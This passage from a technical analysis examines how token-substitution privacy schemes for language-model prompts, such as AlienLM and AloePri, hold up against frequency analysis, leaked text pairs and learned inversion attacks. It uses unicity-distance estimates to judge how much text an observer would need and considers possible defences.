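| Comparison text | Right token among 10 | Right token among 100 | Trained model's BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Chinese text | 0.14% | 1.01% | 0.01 |
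| Medical dialogues | 0.43% | 3.83% | 0.55 |
| Other texts from the same collection | 3.19% | 16.51% | 2.10 |

For tokens, the subject and style of the comparison text matter as well as its language. Comparison text from the same collection made the right token 16 times as likely to be among the 100 candidates as general Chinese text did. A provider that serves many hospitals might well have such text.

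The last column shows the results of a language model trained to solve substitution ciphers. Before reading a text, it replaces each symbol with its frequency rank, where 1 is the most common. If each word and full stop counts as a symbol and ties are ranked in order of appearance, "the gate is shut. the gate is open." becomes 1 2 3 5 4 1 2 3 6 4. These numbers don't depend on the secret list of substitutes, so the model can learn from examples which patterns of repetition go with which texts. Its best BLEU score was 2.10 out of 100, so it recovered almost none of the wording.

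These results aren't directly comparable with Kim and Kang's, because it is much easier to include the right answer in a list of 100 candidates than to get it in a single guess. Neither paper states how much text the observer had. This is a serious omission, because the amount of text largely determines whether a substitution cipher can be solved.

### How much text would be enough

Shannon's unicity distance gives a rough answer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has $128{,}000!$ possible orders, so a random one has

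$$H(K) = \log_2(128{,}000!) \approx 2.0 \text{ million bits}.$$

If all tokens were equally likely and independent, each would carry $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17.0$ bits. Suppose the real figure is 3.7 bits, as in the Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues scored. The redundancy is then about 13.3 bits a token, and

$$U = \frac{2.0 \text{ million}}{13.3} \approx 150{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

That is about 680 chatbot answers of the average length in the 2024 study. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the assumption about English. With 5 bits per token instead of 3.7, it rises to about 166,000.

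Rank matching would need 25 million tokens to separate the 100th most common token from the 101st, so it uses very little of the information in a text. Most of the remaining information is in the order of the tokens, as with letters in Ravi and Knight's experiments.

The calculation is for recovering the entire list of substitutes, but a text of 150,000 tokens would not contain most of the vocabulary. If frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, about 34,000 of the 128,000 tokens would appear, and about 23,000 of those would appear only once. The other 94,000 would remain unknown, and matching them to their substitutes accounts for 1.4 million of the 2.0 million bits. The observer doesn't need them to read this text, but would need some of them to read the next one. A name that appears once is also hard to identify, because its immediate context is the only clue.

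AlienLM's lists are far from random, which reduces the number of possible keys. If "come" becomes "world", then "world" becomes "come", and this symmetry alone halves $H(K)$ to about 1.0 million bits. The program also looks for each token's partner among its 100 nearest neighbours in meaning. Ignoring the few tokens left over at the end, that allows at most

$$64{,}000 \times \log_2 100 \approx 425{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

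which brings the unicity distance down to about 32,000 tokens.

AlienLM can also generate a different list for each user from a secret number called a *seed*. There can't be more lists than seeds, so with a 128-bit seed the unicity distance is only about ten tokens. The text would still be safe from an exhaustive search, because nobody can try all $2^{128}$ seeds. But an observer who knew the rest of the procedure could try small seeds, and the paper's tests used seeds 42 to 46.

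It is also possible that 150,000 tokens contain enough information to identify most of the common tokens but that no practical program can extract it. The trained model's failure is only weak evidence for this, since other programs might do better.

### Attacks that use more than frequency

Pairing tokens by meaning helps the model, but it can also help a human observer infer the original text. In one of Kim and Kang's examples, a user writes "Please rotate the AWS access key", a request to replace a password for Amazon's cloud service. With every ordinary token substituted, it becomes "Bitte Rotation a Laws accessibility keyValue". "Bitte" is German for "please", and most of the other words are close to the originals, so an observer could guess the subject without counting tokens. Numbers also tend to become similar numbers, such as 116 for 16.

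Kim and Kang asked language models to translate substituted text back into English. The best, GPT-5.1, scored 11.6 out of 100 on BLEU after seeing 20 examples with their translations. But a translation can reveal the text's subject and still have a low BLEU score.

They also tested what an observer could do with leaked pairs of original and substituted texts. They report that even with 1,000 pairs, their program recovered less than 0.22% of tokens, because known substitutions don't reveal unknown ones. However, the substitution keeps tokens in order, so someone with the right tokeniser can line up a leaked pair and read off every substitution in it. The 1,000 pairs contained 19,673 different tokens, about 15% of the vocabulary. If these were the most common tokens, they would make up about 85% of running text under an exact Zipf law. Ten pairs contained 972 different tokens, which would make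 up about 60% on the same assumptions.

Even without a leak, an observer may be able to identify some tokens by guessing a likely phrase, which is Shannon's method of probable words. If many replies begin with the same run of substitutes, the run could stand for a stock phrase such as "As an AI language model,". A correct guess would identify each of those tokens wherever else it occurred.

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) presents an attack on ObfusLM, a defence that shuffles the vocabulary and also blends the lists of values that represent similar tokens. The attack recovered 73.5% of tokens from a set of film reviews, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. One review called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The earlier attack produced "impersonality grim looks as wealthiest ladies", and the new one produced "a refreshingly grim look at young women".

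The earlier attack learned only from examples that the researchers had made with their own disguise, so it did worse on the target's slightly different one. DeepInvert also learns from the target's disguised text, without knowing what any of it means. It works on the lists of values rather than token counts, and Huang and colleagues did not try it on AlienLM or AloePri, so their result is no evidence that either system is broken. The result does show that a low recovery rate may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence.

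### Changing keys, adding substitutes and splitting tokens

The most direct defence against counting is to change the secret list before the observer has enough text. With AlienLM, each new list requires retraining the model, which took just under 12 hours on four high-end graphics chips for the smaller models. A busy company could exchange 150,000 tokens in less time. Kim and Kang tried training one model on five lists, but it kept only 64% of the original score, compared with 79% for models trained on one list each. Changing the list in AloePri requires no training, but the user has to disguise the whole model again and send it to the provider.

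Giving common tokens several substitutes would flatten the counts, as frequency smoothing does for databases. If no substitute could appear more often than the 10,000th most common token, then under an exact Zipf law the most common token would need 10,000 substitutes, and the vocabulary would grow from 128,000 to about 216,000. An attacker could still get clues from the neighbours of each substitute, as with ciphers that give each letter several substitutes.

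The model would also have to treat all 10,000 substitutes as the same token. *NOIR* (2026), a paper on generating code privately, similarly warns that a model performs worse when random noise changes a token's representation from one prompt to the next. A fixed set of substitutes would be easier to learn than fresh noise, so performance might drop less, but neither AlienLM nor AloePri tests this.

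Substituting characters harms a model's performance much more than substituting tokens. When Kim and Kang replaced individual characters and retrained the models, the models scored only about a third as high as they had originally and solved none of the problems in a mathematics test. Guessing on multiple-choice questions accounted for most of the remaining score. Changing the characters breaks words into unfamiliar tokens. It also gives an observer an easier cipher to solve, because there are far fewer characters than tokens.

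In *Subword Embedding from Bytes Gains Privacy without Sacrificing Accuracy and Complexity*, Zhang and Xu (2024) assign each token a random series of eight symbols from a set of 256, and the model combines the eight into a single representation. In their tests on translation and other tasks, accuracy was about as good as with ordinary tokens, and sometimes better.

Zhang and Xu designed this for *federated learning*, in which people's devices train a shared model and send the server only the changes to it. These changes reveal which tokens a device's text contained if the vocabulary is an ordinary one, but only which symbols it used if tokens share symbols. A single training example had about 25 different tokens but more than 120 different symbols, and they point out that almost all of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary contain at least one of those symbols.

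That comparison is too generous to the defence. A token in the text must have all eight of its symbols among those the device used. With 120 symbols, only about

$$50{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{120}{256}\right)^8 \approx 120$$

other tokens would pass this test by chance, so an observer who knew the assignments could rule out nearly all the rest. The protection is much better when a device trains on many examples at once, because together they use nearly every symbol.

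Zhang and Xu argue that frequency analysis doesn't apply to their scheme. Their argument would not hold for a provider that sees a prompt's symbols in order, because every "the" would produce the same eight symbols. The provider could treat each group of eight as one substitute and count the groups.
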